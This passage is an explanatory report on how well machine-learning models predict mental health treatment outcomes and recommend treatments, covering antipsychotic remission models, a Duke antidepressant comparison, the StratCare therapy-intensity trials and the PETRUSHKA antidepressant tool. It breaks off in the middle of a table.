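Records can also have a more limited use. In *Precision Mental Health* (2025), researchers estimated the effects of duloxetine and vortioxetine using four trials, and used records from Duke University's health system only to describe the patients for whom they wanted predictions. They ignored which of the two drugs those patients had received, so clinicians' reasons for prescribing could not distort the estimated effects.

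## Antipsychotic response models tested in new trials

Random assignment removes confounding by indication, but a model trained on one trial may still fail on patients in another. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues published the best-known test of this in January 2024, in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*. They built models to predict who would improve on antipsychotic medication, the standard drug treatment for schizophrenia, and tested each model on trials it had not learned from. The models predicted outcomes but did not choose between treatments, so the results apply only indirectly to recommendation systems. But such tests are rare for depression. A review by He and colleagues covers 19 antidepressant studies and describes only one that tested its models between two randomized trials.

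### Five similar trials

The team used five trials funded by the drug company Janssen, which enrolled patients from 2004 to 2009 at 194 sites on four continents. Each trial randomly assigned people with schizophrenia to an antipsychotic or a placebo. All five measured symptoms with the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), on which a clinician rates 30 items for a total score of 30 to 210, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms. Of 1,962 people enrolled, 1,513 had a score after four weeks. Two trials covered adults with chronic illness (430 and 481 of these patients), and the other three covered adults in a first episode (321), teenagers (182) and older adults (99).

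The models could use 217 predictors, including demographics, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, movement problems, blood and urine tests, and the assigned treatment. Some were interaction terms, which let a characteristic affect the prediction differently for patients on the drug and patients on placebo. The main method was the elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of less useful predictors, some of them to zero.

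The main outcome was remission, meaning that none of eight core symptoms was worse than mild at week four. The full definition also requires this to last six months. The team repeated the analysis with three other outcomes: a fall of at least 25 percent in the PANSS score, a fall of at least 50 percent, and the percentage change itself. The share of patients with a good outcome depended heavily on the definition. In the first-episode trial, 82 percent had at least a 25 percent fall, 47 percent were in remission and 37 percent had at least a 50 percent fall.

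### Accuracy at each step

Chekroud and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of remitting patients and the share of non-remitting patients that the model correctly identifies. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when an outcome is rare. Only 12 of the 182 teenagers halved their PANSS score, so a model that predicted failure for every teenager would be right 93 percent of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

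The figures in the last column of the table are illustrative and do not come from the study. They are based on the assumptions that 35 in 100 patients remit, which is close to the actual rate, and that the model identifies patients who remit and patients who do not equally well.

| Test patients | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Tests better than chance | Remission if the model forecasts it / if not |
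|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients the model learned from | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 | 58% / 17% |
| Held-back patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 | 45% / 26% |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 | 39% / 31% |
| One trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 | 39% / 31% |

The 0.60 is probably slightly too high, because the team used the same held-back patients to pick the best of 400 settings for each model. The pattern was the same for the other three outcomes and for random forests, which average many decision trees and can pick up more complex relationships.

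The study's abstract describes performance outside the original trial as no better than chance, which is slightly too harsh, since five of the 25 tests beat chance. PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) went further, reporting that models "failed to break 50%" in other trials, although the average was 54 percent. Still, a clinician could do little with a forecast that separates patients with a 39 percent chance of remission from those with a 31 percent chance.

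### Why the models did not carry over

Differences between patients do not seem to be the main reason the models carried over poorly to new trials. First-episode patients did start with more severe symptoms than the teenagers (an average PANSS score of 103 against 90) and improved about three times as much. But the two trials of chronically ill adults were very alike, with average starting scores of 92.4 and 92.9 and remission rates of 30 and 32 percent, and Chekroud and colleagues found little evidence that models carried over well even between the most similar trials. The three successful pairs all came from the first-episode and chronic adult trials, which suggests that similarity helps somewhat, but this pattern was not consistent across the other outcomes.

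Trial context may also affect how well a model predicts. A trial's entry criteria, recruitment methods and treatment schedule are the same for all its patients, so a model trained on that trial alone cannot learn how they affect recovery. Training on four trials adds some variation in context, but it did not improve average performance. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because four trials offer few contexts to learn from, and all five trials had similar protocols and the same sponsor. Ordinary clinics probably differ from one another more than these trials did.

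The figures fit best with overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of one dataset. Balanced accuracy fell by 18 points, and 12 of those points were lost within the models' own trial. *WHY VALIDATION MATTERS* (Chekroud, 2018), a conference abstract on an earlier analysis, also suggests overfitting. That analysis used 125 predictors and the 25 percent criterion. Balanced accuracy was between 0.75 and 1.00 on the patients each model had learned from. When Chekroud split each trial in half and trained a model on one half, balanced accuracy on the other half was between 0.48 and 0.61. Both halves came from the same trial, so a change of context cannot explain the failure. However, some failure was to be expected, because halving the smallest trial left only about 50 patients to learn from.

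Chekroud and colleagues also suggest that the trials collected the wrong information or too little of it, which would explain why forecasts were mediocre even within a trial. For instance, the trials had no data on patients' social circumstances or on how symptoms changed early in treatment.

### The case that there were too many predictors

Three months later, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) replied in *The path toward generalizable clinical prediction models* that 217 predictors were too many for 1,513 patients. Adding predictors helps at first, because some of them carry information. Beyond some point it makes forecasts for new patients worse, because each useless predictor adds a chance of fitting a coincidence in the training data. Statisticians call this the peaking phenomenon. If it caused the poor results, those results are weak evidence about whether a better-designed model could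 work across trials.

The published version, *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025), tests the argument on 18 placebo-controlled trials of the antipsychotics risperidone and paliperidone. The trials include the original five and provide outcomes for 4,634 patients. The researchers used only 33 predictors: the 30 PANSS items, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or placebo.

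The researchers first pooled the patients from all 18 trials and drew training and test groups at random, in the same sizes as in the original four-trial training, so differences between trials could not affect the result. The elastic net had an average balanced accuracy of 0.58. When they added 184 columns of random numbers, for a total of 217 predictors, this fell to 0.54, the same as in the original study. The balanced accuracy of random forests fell from 0.61 to 0.53 with 104 random columns.

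Useless predictors alone can therefore produce results as poor as the original ones, but this does not show that they caused the original results. Test groups of this size give such variable results that all five original elastic net figures were also within the range expected without the random columns. For random forests, two of the five were below that range. The random numbers also stand in for real measurements, such as blood tests, some of which may be slightly informative.

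The other experiments are more persuasive. A combination of five kinds of model had a balanced accuracy of 0.60 when trained on 384 patients and 0.63 when trained on 4,384. On 1,508 patients from three further trials, which had no placebo group, it reached 0.68. The researchers also left out each of the 18 trials in turn, trained on the other 17 and tested on the one left out. In 16 cases, the result was within the range they had found for randomly drawn patients. Patients from a new trial were therefore usually about as predictable as new patients from the training trials, which is direct evidence that context was not a major obstacle here.

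Hieronymus and colleagues used simulated data to work out what kinds of predictors might remain to be found. When 10 predictors had a correlation of 0.35 with the outcome and 90 were useless, the elastic net achieved 94 percent of the best possible performance after learning from 400 patients. When 50 predictors had a correlation of only 0.05 and 450 were useless, it achieved 41 percent, even with 1,600 patients. Hieronymus and colleagues infer that researchers would already have found any strong, simple predictor of antipsychotic response. Any remaining predictors are probably weak or complex, so researchers will need larger samples and a more careful choice of predictors. They cannot try every combination, since there are more than 10³⁹ ways to choose 33 predictors from 217.

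The claim became more cautious between the two versions. In 2024 the researchers wrote that the peaking phenomenon was the more likely explanation. In 2025 they called it a sufficient explanation and accepted that differences between trials may also have contributed. They describe their results as "far from being clinically useful" and raise the possibility that the models learned little more than how close each patient started to the threshold for remission. Remission means falling below a fixed threshold, so a patient who starts just above it needs only a small improvement, and a model that recognized such patients would still beat chance in every trial.

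### Later successes, and what carried over

The clearest success since then involves two trials that differed more than most of the original five. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (Coutts, Mena and colleagues, 2025) used a US trial of 594 people with established schizophrenia and a European trial of 323 people in a first episode. Two members of the team had worked on the 2024 study. After three months, 31 percent of the US patients and 68 percent of the European patients were in remission. The researchers trained a model on each trial with 91 predictors, including two cognitive tests, and tested it on the other. They chose settings using one group of patients and measured accuracy on another, which avoids the small bias in the original 0.60.

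| Outcome | Measure | US model: own trial → European trial | European model: own trial → US trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | Balanced accuracy | 0.69 → 0.64 | 0.62 → 0.66 |
| Total symptom score | Correlation | 0.68 → 0.40 | 0.44 → 0.58 |
| Percentage change in symptoms | Correlation | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.14 |

Models predicting remission or the final symptom score still worked in the other trial. Percentage change, which is closer to what clinicians mean by response, was hard to predict even within one trial, and models predicting a 25 percent fall in symptoms failed completely in the other. This fits the worry about starting severity, because people who begin with more severe symptoms tend to end with more symptoms, whatever the treatment does.

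Coutts and colleagues argue that starting severity only partly explains the remission model's performance. If severity explained all of it, they reason, the model should do best for patients with very high or very low starting scores. The US model instead did best in the middle half, with balanced accuracies of 0.60 to 0.62. This supports their argument, but these figures are well below the 0.69 for the whole group, so severity probably accounts for some of the overall performance. The European model did not show the same pattern.

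Calibration was worse than discrimination. The US model overestimated the risk of not remitting among first-episode patients, as expected of a model trained on people with long-standing illness. In the European trial, its predictions differed from observed frequencies by an average of 23 percentage points, while researchers usually want 10 or less. Coutts and colleagues suggest adjusting the probabilities to local patients (recalibration) and say the models are not ready for clinical use.

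In depression research, model performance in a new study also depended on the outcome being predicted. *Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome with antidepressant medications* (2021) tested models from the US STAR\*D trial on data from a Canadian study. The models predicted remission about as well as before, but they predicted response less well.

Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, contrast their results with the 2024 failure. They trained a model on 366 depressed inpatients in Münster, Germany, and tested it on nine other groups totaling more than 2,600 people. The model used five predictors, such as neuroticism and general functioning, and its estimates had an average correlation of 0.60 with actual depression scores from the same assessment. It was therefore estimating how depressed people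 already were. For scores after treatment, available in five groups, the correlation was 0.50 overall and only 0.20 in a group whose therapy had lasted 20 months on average. Patients who are more depressed than others before treatment often remain so afterward, so such a correlation does not show that the model can forecast who will benefit.

Other tests suggest that the loss of accuracy varies widely. *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* (2023) tested models from three Dutch care organizations, which had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.80 both at their own organization and at the other two. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* (2025) reviewed four externally tested studies of how well people with psychosis function in daily life. Performance fell in all four, by as little as 2.3 percent in one and from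 78.9 to 59.3 percent in another. A model's results in its own dataset therefore don't reliably predict how much accuracy it will lose elsewhere.

### From forecasts to choices

None of these models estimates which of two treatments is better for a patient. In the 18 trials that Hieronymus and colleagues pooled, 36.4 percent of patients on an antipsychotic were in remission after four weeks, compared with 31.1 percent on placebo. These figures exclude patients who had dropped out, which was more common on placebo, so the real benefit of the drugs may be larger. But many patients improved without an active drug, so a model that forecasts remission will partly identify people who would have recovered anyway.

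A model can make poor forecasts and still recommend the right drug. Suppose it predicts a 40 percent chance of remission on drug A and 30 percent on drug B, while the true chances at a new clinic are 55 and 45 percent. Both forecasts are 15 points too low, but the difference between them is correct, so the model still correctly recommends A. The errors cancel only if they are the same for both treatments. The European model that Coutts and colleagues built had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 for patients on the antipsychotic haloperidol and 0.54 for those on quetiapine. These groups had only 62 and 65 patients, so the gap may be exaggerated, but a comparison of the two drugs would combine a useful forecast for haloperidol with one for quetiapine that is barely better than chance.

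Differences between treatments are usually smaller than differences between patients, which makes them harder to estimate. A dataset too small to predict patients' outcomes reliably is therefore unlikely to support reliable treatment choices.

### Carrying a treatment difference to Duke's patients

One proposed remedy is to estimate the treatment difference separately in several trials, measure how much it varies between them, and include that variation in the uncertainty of predictions for patients elsewhere. *Precision Mental Health* applies this approach to two antidepressants, duloxetine and vortioxetine. The researchers used data from four trials, with 1,847 patients on these drugs, to make predictions for 2,172 patients at Duke. The outcome was the change in the MADRS depression score over about eight weeks.

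The method has two stages. First, a causal forest trained on each trial estimates the difference between the drugs for a person with a given Duke patient's characteristics, so every patient gets four estimates. The second stage averages the four, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and puts a 95 percent prediction interval around the result:

average difference ± t × √(SE² + θ²)

SE is the uncertainty of the average, and θ² is the variance of the true difference between trials. The multiplier t is 4.30 with only four trials, compared with about 2 with many, because four trials give only a very rough estimate of how much trials vary.

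Duloxetine's estimated advantage over vortioxetine averaged 2.5 MADRS points and was positive for every Duke patient. The intervals averaged 8.5 points wide, so a typical one ran from about −1.7 (vortioxetine better) to 6.8 (duloxetine better). Only 38 of the 2,172 patients (1.75 percent) had an interval that excluded zero. The intervals were this wide in large part because there were few trials. With ten trials and the same values under the square root, t would be 2.31, and the typical interval would run from about 0.2 to 4.8.

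The 38 patients may not benefit unusually from duloxetine. Their ages and weights were close to average and varied much less than those of the other patients. Estimates are generally most precise for typical patients, so these 38 may be the ones about whom the trials provide the most information. The predicted differences also varied little across all Duke patients, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points. In practice, the method recommends the same drug to everyone, so it does not help match patients to drugs.

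Even these wide intervals are valid only under two assumptions about the Duke patients. One is that people with the same combination of characteristics could have appeared in each trial. The groups were similar in age, weight, sex and severity of depression at the start, but other illnesses and medications were much more common among the Duke patients:

| Characteristic | Range across the four trials | Duke patients |
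|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.2–3.8% | 61.0% |
| Diabetes | 1.4–4.8% | 20.7% |
| Antidepressant on record | 1.7–33.5% | 58.2% |

By these percentages, only about 46 of the 1,847 trial patients had recorded anxiety, so the trials provide very little information about how anxiety affects the choice for most of Duke's patients. The Duke group could also include people treated for bipolar disorder, whereas everyone in the trials had a main diagnosis of a major depressive episode.

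The other assumption is that, for people with the same characteristics, the true difference at Duke comes from the same normal distribution as the differences in the trials. Duke would then differ from a trial about as much as the trials differ from one another. Four trials cannot show whether this is true of an ordinary health system. In simulations, the intervals usually contained the true difference at least 95 percent of the time, but less often for people of unusual ages. They also did somewhat worse when the differences between trials were not normally distributed.

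The trials may also share a bias that this kind of interval would not capture. Two of them excluded people who had previously failed to respond to duloxetine but had no such rule for vortioxetine, which was still experimental. Duloxetine may therefore look better in these trials than it would among Duke's patients. The researchers did not compare their predictions with Duke patients' outcomes on the two drugs. That comparison would bring back confounding by indication, so a convincing test would require randomly assigning patients within the health system.

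## StratCare: choosing the intensity of talking therapy in England

StratCare works within NHS Talking Therapies, an English program, and recommends how intensive a patient's first treatment should be. It is one of the few recommendation systems that researchers have tested by randomly deciding which clinicians see its advice. Moggia and colleagues used records from the same program, but their rules chose between two kinds of therapy.

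### Stepped and stratified care

NHS Talking Therapies, formerly Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT), sees more than a million patients a year, according to *Data-Driven Exploration of National Health Service Talking Therapies Care Pathways*. Patients complete the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at every session, and *Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service* describes the program's services as the most highly measured in NHS mental health care.

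The program offers two levels of treatment. Low-intensity treatment is guided self-help that draws on CBT. A practitioner helps the patient learn coping skills in up to eight half-hour sessions. High-intensity treatment is a full course of psychotherapy, such as CBT or counseling, with up to 20 one-hour sessions.

Under stepped care, most patients start with low-intensity treatment and move up if they are still unwell. This keeps costs down and lets the service treat more people, but patients who need more help get it later. *Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies* points out that moving up means changing therapist and often waiting again. Stratified care tries to avoid the delay by matching each patient to a treatment intensity at the start. The Canadian depression guideline, *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023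 Update*, describes both models as effective and cost-effective.

In practice the two overlap. A clinician writing for the National Elf Service, a website that appraises mental health research, notes that many English services already let patients with recurrent or complicated depression start at the higher level.

### From questionnaires to a recommendation

The model behind StratCare comes from Delgadillo, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Case complexity as a guide for psychological treatment selection*. They had records of 2,202 patients from one service in northern England, of whom 1,512 had complete data. They built the model on half of those 1,512 and tested it on the other half.

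The outcome was "reliable and clinically significant improvement". For depression, this means the PHQ-9 score falls by at least 6 points and ends below 10. For anxiety, the GAD-7 score must fall by at least 5 points and end below 8.

The team used LASSO, a close relative of the elastic net in the antipsychotic studies, to build one index for depression and one for anxiety. Each index is a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics after conversion to a common scale. A higher index means a worse outlook.

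| Characteristic | Weight in depression index | Weight in anxiety index |
|---|---|---|
| Starting PHQ-9 score | 0.085 | 0.138 |
| Starting GAD-7 score | 0.034 | −0.094 |
| Unemployed | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| Avoids other people | 0.050 | 0.072 |
| Suspicious of others | 0.016 | 0.052 |
| Impulsive | 0 | 0.056 |
| Dependent on others | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Problems with work and daily life | 0 | 0.057 |
| Younger age | 0.019 | 0.022 |
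| Minority ethnic group | 0 | 0.007 |
| Gender | 0 | 0 |

Each index has a cut-off, which the team chose to balance missed cases against false alarms. A patient counts as "complex" only if both indexes are above their cut-offs, and everyone else is "standard". StratCare recommends high-intensity treatment for complex cases and low-intensity treatment for standard ones. Fixed rules then apply national guidelines. Patients with certain conditions, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, go straight to high-intensity treatment regardless of their indexes.

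In the held-back half of the data, the AUC was 0.64 for depression and 0.70 for anxiety. At that level of accuracy, StratCare will put many patients in the wrong group.

Both indexes are prognostic. StratCare is based on the assumption that patients with the worst outlook would also gain most from more intensive therapy.

The 2017 study offered some support for this assumption. Among complex cases, the odds of depression improving were 2.23 times as high for patients who went straight to high-intensity treatment as for those who had low-intensity treatment first (95 percent interval 1.21 to 4.13). Among standard cases, the odds ratio was 1.38 and not significant. But the two ratios are too imprecise to show that complex cases benefit more than standard cases. Clinicians had chosen the treatments, so confounding by indication could also have affected both ratios.

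### The 2018–2019 trial

*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in four services in northern England. An independent assistant randomly assigned 30 clinicians, 15 to StratCare and 15 to usual stepped care. These clinicians carried out first assessments by telephone but did not treat the patients they assessed. Both groups entered the same data into the software, but only the StratCare clinicians saw a recommendation, which they discussed with the patient before deciding together.

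Between August 2018 and February 2019, 951 eligible patients began treatment, 583 in the StratCare group and 368 in the stepped care group. The main outcome was improvement in depression by the last session a patient attended, among the 802 patients whose PHQ-9 score was high enough at the start.

| Result | StratCare | Stepped care | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression improved, all patients | 52.3% | 45.1% | 1.40 (1.04–1.87) |
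| Depression improved, standard cases | 58.3% | 48.3% | 1.50 (1.07–2.09) |
| Depression improved, complex cases | 39.4% | 33.8% | 1.28 (0.70–2.35) |
| Anxiety improved, all patients | 49.4% | 46.2% | 1.19 (0.90–1.57) |
| Received high-intensity treatment | 56.9% | 29.1% | – |
| Dropped out of treatment | 30.6% | 30.7% | – |

The main result was barely statistically significant. The trial randomized clinicians, and patients of the same clinician may have similar outcomes, which makes the results less certain. The researchers tested for this similarity, found no significant evidence of it (p = 0.11), and left it out of the final analysis. With 30 clinicians, this test can easily miss a small effect. If differences between clinicians accounted for only 2 percent of the variation in outcomes, the confidence interval would widen to about 0.98 to 2.01 and the result would no longer be significant.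 The true percentage may well be lower, because the clinicians who assessed patients did not provide the treatment.

StratCare cost about £105 more per patient, mainly because more patients had the longer treatment. The researchers estimated a 50 percent chance that it is cost-effective if a service is willing to pay £1,320 for each additional patient who improves, and a 90 percent chance at £3,050. These figures exclude later use of health services and do not measure quality of life.

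In this trial, the chosen treatment matched the software's recommendation for 89.7 percent of StratCare patients. The match was 63.3 percent in the stepped care group, where clinicians could not see what the software would have recommended. The assessing clinicians had volunteered for the trial and were referring patients to someone else, which may have made the advice easier to accept. The trial paper does not report why clinicians and patients departed from the recommendation in the other 60 StratCare cases, or whether they were right to.

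### Better matching or more therapy?

The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *StratCare Trial* (2018), predicted that the benefit would appear specifically in complex cases, but the significant gain was in standard cases. The trial therefore did not confirm the theory behind StratCare. It also does not prove that StratCare fails for complex cases, since only 225 patients were in that group and the odds ratios of 1.28 and 1.50 could easily differ by chance.

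Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that patients may have done better simply because more of them received high-intensity therapy. They cite evidence that services with a larger share of patients in such therapy tend to have better results. If this explains the gain, the services could have achieved it without an algorithm by offering more high-intensity therapy.

Much of the extra therapy did not come from the learned model. In the StratCare group, 286 patients went straight to high-intensity treatment, but only 160 patients in the group were complex cases, so at least 126 of the 286 were standard cases. Departures from the recommendation can account for at most 60 of these, so the guideline rules must account for at least 66. The stepped care clinicians worked under the same national guidelines, but only 79 of their 368 patients went straight to high-intensity treatment. Part of StratCare's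 effect may have come from applying existing guidelines more strictly.

However, extra therapy does not easily explain the whole gain. The share of patients in high-intensity treatment rose by 28 percentage points, and the share who improved rose by 7. If extra therapy was the only cause, it must have raised the chance of improving by about 26 points for the additional patients who received it, which is a large effect. Better matching would also need a large effect, because it can only help patients whose treatment it changes. The data are compatible with a gain of anything from almost nothing to about 14 points, so the true gain may be smaller than 7.

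The figures for standard cases are even harder to explain. At least 41 percent of those in the StratCare group received high-intensity treatment. The trial paper does not give the figure for standard cases in stepped care, but if it was close to that group's average of 29 percent, the difference was about 12 points. That could produce the observed 10-point gain only if high-intensity treatment helped nearly everyone who received it because of StratCare. The difference in treatment would be larger if stepped care clinicians had reserved most of their high-intensity places for complex cases. If they did not, chance or some other difference between the groups probably contributed to the gain.

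### Unequal groups

One such difference could come from recruitment. Clinicians in both groups had about the same time for assessments, but those using StratCare screened 879 patients and the others screened 574. The researchers suggest that StratCare sped up decisions, while stepped care clinicians sometimes had to consult a colleague or supervisor. But clinicians knew which group they were in when they invited patients to take part, so they may also have recruited different kinds of patients.

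The groups differed at the start. StratCare patients had higher PHQ-9 scores (16.1 against 14.5 on average), were more often unemployed (22.5 against 15.2 percent) and were more often complex cases (27.4 against 17.7 percent). These differences should have made improvement less likely in the StratCare group. The odds ratio is about 1.33 before adjusting for starting PHQ-9 scores and 1.40 after. The measured differences therefore do not explain StratCare's advantage and may have hidden part of it. Unmeasured differences, such as in motivation, could have made the advantage look larger or smaller than it was.

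The trial also excluded patients who never attended a session, and attendance could depend on which treatment they had been offered. This probably matters little. If all these patients had been depressed enough for the main analysis and none had improved, the improvement rates would be 38 percent for StratCare and 31 percent for stepped care, about the same gap as in the main analysis.

Two other features may have favored StratCare. Its clinicians had an extra hour of training, partly on how to discuss treatment options with patients, which might have helped patients engage with the treatment they chose. The researchers also measured outcomes at the last session, which on average came later for StratCare patients because more of them had the longer treatment. Depression often eases with time, so a later measurement can look better even if the treatment made no difference.

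### A trial that could separate the explanations

Comparing StratCare with usual care cannot show whether any benefit comes from better matching or from more therapy. That would take another group of patients who receive as much high-intensity treatment as the StratCare group, but without the algorithm deciding who gets it.

An invented example shows why. A service has 100 patients, of whom 25 are complex cases, and has 28 extra places in high-intensity treatment. The algorithm gives 25 places to complex cases and 3 to standard ones, while a lottery would on average give 7 to complex cases and 21 to standard ones.

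| If high-intensity treatment raises the chance of improving by… | Extra patients who improve, algorithm | Extra patients who improve, lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points for everyone | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 30 points for complex cases, 0 for standard cases | 7.5 | 2.1 |

In both rows, the algorithm does better than usual care, which provides none of the extra places. Only the comparison with the lottery shows whether it matters who gets those places.

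A lottery might be hard to justify to patients. Clinicians could instead fill the extra places using their own judgment, which would test whether the algorithm chooses better than they do. The places could also go to the patients with the highest PHQ-9 scores, to test whether a learned model is better than a single questionnaire. Comparing StratCare with a version that uses only the guideline rules would show how much the model adds to them.

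An earlier field test of a related algorithm, the Leeds Risk Index, provides some evidence for matching. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that patients in stratified care had similar outcomes after a shorter course of treatment, and that fewer of them went through both levels. This is what one would hope for from good matching. High-risk patients also recovered more often, but that difference was not significant, and Delgadillo and colleagues later described the study as too small to test its main hypothesis.

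### Ethnicity as an input

StratCare's inputs include the patient's ethnicity. The 2017 model reduced this to two categories, white British and minority ethnic group. Ethnicity had a weight of zero in the depression index and 0.007 in the anxiety index, about a tenth of the weight of unemployment.

The argument for including ethnicity is that it makes the forecasts more accurate. If patients from minority groups have had worse outcomes at the same level of symptoms, a model without ethnicity will overestimate how well they will do and may keep some of them in low-intensity treatment for too long. In StratCare a worse forecast leads to more therapy, so including ethnicity can only move a minority patient toward the more intensive option.

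But worse outcomes in the past may reflect how the service treated these patients rather than how much therapy they needed. More sessions of a therapy that suits them poorly might not help, and high-intensity treatment has longer waiting lists. A single minority category also combines very different groups. Clinicians may find it difficult to tell a patient that a recommendation depended partly on the patient's ethnicity.

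The accuracy argument for using ethnicity is weak because its weights are so small. Removing it from the anxiety index made no detectable difference to the index's predictions (p = 0.77), and the depression index never included it. Services could stop using ethnicity as an input but still record it to check whether the system works equally well for different groups. However, removing it would not guarantee equal treatment, because unemployment has a much larger weight and may be more common in some groups.

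The trial included far too few minority patients to show whether StratCare helps or harms them. The researchers recorded 95.3 percent of the 951 patients as white and only 45 as belonging to any other group, 31 with StratCare and 14 in stepped care.

### StratCare-2

A larger trial is under way. The University of Sheffield's *£1.5m grant to look at clinical and cost-effectiveness of AI-driven care* announced public funding for it, whereas the company MindLife UK had helped fund the first trial. *StratCare Trial 2*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the official registration, describes a plan to recruit 1,252 patients with PHQ-9 scores of at least 10 from 16 services across England.

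The new design fixes several weaknesses of the first trial. The main outcome is the change in PHQ-9 score 12 months after a patient joins, so treatment length no longer affects when the researchers measure it. They will also follow patients up at 6 and 18 months, measure quality of life, and compare the trial's patients with all other patients at the same services. When a clinician and patient decide against the recommendation, the clinician will record why. The researchers will also use interviews to explore whether patients understand and accept the advice and when clinicians consider it inappropriate.

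The researchers randomize whole teams, so clinicians in the stepped care group are less likely to learn how StratCare recommends treatment. But clinicians invite patients after finding out which group their team is in, so the two groups of patients could again differ from the start.

The algorithm seems largely unchanged. The registration describes its inputs and its division into standard and complex cases in almost the same words as the first trial's paper. Clinicians now also enter the patient's previous treatment, but the registration does not list this among the inputs or mention retraining. If the model has not changed, the services in the new trial are using weights fitted to one service's records, which are at least eight years old. Its forecasts may therefore need recalibration, which the registration does not mention either.

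There seem to be no results yet. The trial began on June 27, 2025, was still recruiting in July 2026 and should end on March 31, 2027, according to Tundra Space's *StratCare Trial 2*, a copy of the registration. An older copy on Syfrah listed November 2026 as the end date. Even the new date looks too early, because anyone who joined after March 2026 will not have reached the 12-month follow-up by then.

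StratCare-2 again compares only StratCare and usual stepped care, so a positive result could still come from more therapy. Comparing services may partly test this, as Delgadillo and colleagues suggested after the first trial. Some services already send many patients straight to high-intensity treatment. If StratCare works mainly by sending more patients to that treatment, it should make little difference in those services, whereas a benefit from better matching should persist.

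## PETRUSHKA: ranking antidepressants from records, trials and preferences

PETRUSHKA, a web tool from the University of Oxford, helps patients and clinicians choose an antidepressant once they have agreed that the patient should take one. It combines data from health records and randomized trials with the patient's views on side effects. In 2026 it had a positive result in a randomized trial, which few such tools have had.

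*Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes how a consultation using PETRUSHKA works. The clinician can first rule out drugs that do not suit the patient's medical history or other medication. The patient then picks the side effects they most want to avoid, or skips this step. The software shows three antidepressants. For each one, it displays up to five dots to show how strongly it recommends the drug, along with the predicted chances of the side effects the patient picked. It reveals a drug's name only after the patient and clinician have selected that drug.

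### What comes from records and what from trials

To avoid confounding by indication, PETRUSHKA uses records only to predict how a patient would fare on one drug, fluoxetine, and takes the differences between drugs from trials.

The records come from QResearch, a database of English general practices. The team selected 187,757 adults who had started fluoxetine, the most prescribed antidepressant in the data. They used all of these patients to predict who stops taking the drug, but only 16,384, or about 9 percent, had a usable depression score about two months later, according to Liu, Salanti and colleagues (2022) in *Development and validation of a meta-learner*. The symptom model was trained only on this smaller group, so missing questionnaires could bias it.

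The symptom model uses 31 characteristics, including the starting PHQ-9 score, age, deprivation in the patient's area, other illnesses and earlier treatment. A regression and a neural network each predict the PHQ-9 score, and a second network combines their predictions. The team then converts the result to the Hamilton scale, which most of the trials used.

The trial data cover 40,013 people in 130 double-blind trials of 16 antidepressants. The team had individual patient data from every trial and analyzed it with network meta-analysis, which compares many drugs at once, including pairs that no trial compared directly. If some trials compared drug A with drug B and others compared B with C, their combined results give an estimate for A against C.

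The difference between a drug and fluoxetine can vary with ten patient characteristics: age, sex, total Hamilton score, and seven single Hamilton items on suicidal thoughts, sleep, anxiety, physical symptoms and insight into the illness. Adding the two parts gives the prediction for any drug X:

score on X = score on fluoxetine (from records) + difference between X and fluoxetine (from trials)

Discontinuation, meaning that the patient stops the drug for any reason, works differently. The records give the patient's probability of stopping fluoxetine, which the software converts to odds by dividing it by one minus itself. It then multiplies the odds by a single odds ratio for each drug, which the team estimated from published trial results:

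odds of stopping X = odds of stopping fluoxetine × odds ratio for X

General practice records of side effects were too poor to use, so the side-effect predictions are based on trials alone. Paroxetine is the reference drug because it had the most patients (5,720). The predictions cover 30 side effects, but only 12 had enough data for a model based on individual patients. The team dropped any of these models with an AUC below 0.55, a low threshold. For the other side effects, the tool uses published trial results.

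### An invented patient and three drugs

The numbers in this example, including the side-effect rates in the table, are invented. Suppose we predict from the records that a woman will have a Hamilton score of 14 after eight weeks on fluoxetine and a 30 percent chance of stopping it. The trials suggest that, for someone like her, drug B would lower the final score by 1.0 point more than fluoxetine, and drug C by 0.4 more. The odds ratios for stopping, compared with fluoxetine, are 1.2 for B and 0.8 for C. Her odds of stopping fluoxetine are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.429. Multiplying by 1.2 gives odds of 0.514 for B, or a 34.0 percent chance of stopping.

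| Prediction | Fluoxetine | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton score after eight weeks | 14.0 | 13.0 | 13.6 |
| Chance of stopping the drug | 30.0% | 34.0% | 25.5% |
| Chance of nausea | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| Chance of weight gain | 5% | 20% | 6% |

To combine these predictions, the software converts each one to a value between 0 and 1. Symptoms, discontinuation and side effects each count for a third of the total, and the side-effect third is divided among the individual side effects according to the patient's preferences. Ostinelli and colleagues call the conversion a "partial value function" but do not describe its shape. The next table uses a simple version: for each outcome, the worst drug gets 0, the best gets 1, and the remaining drug falls in proportion between them.

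| Value | Fluoxetine | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer symptoms | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
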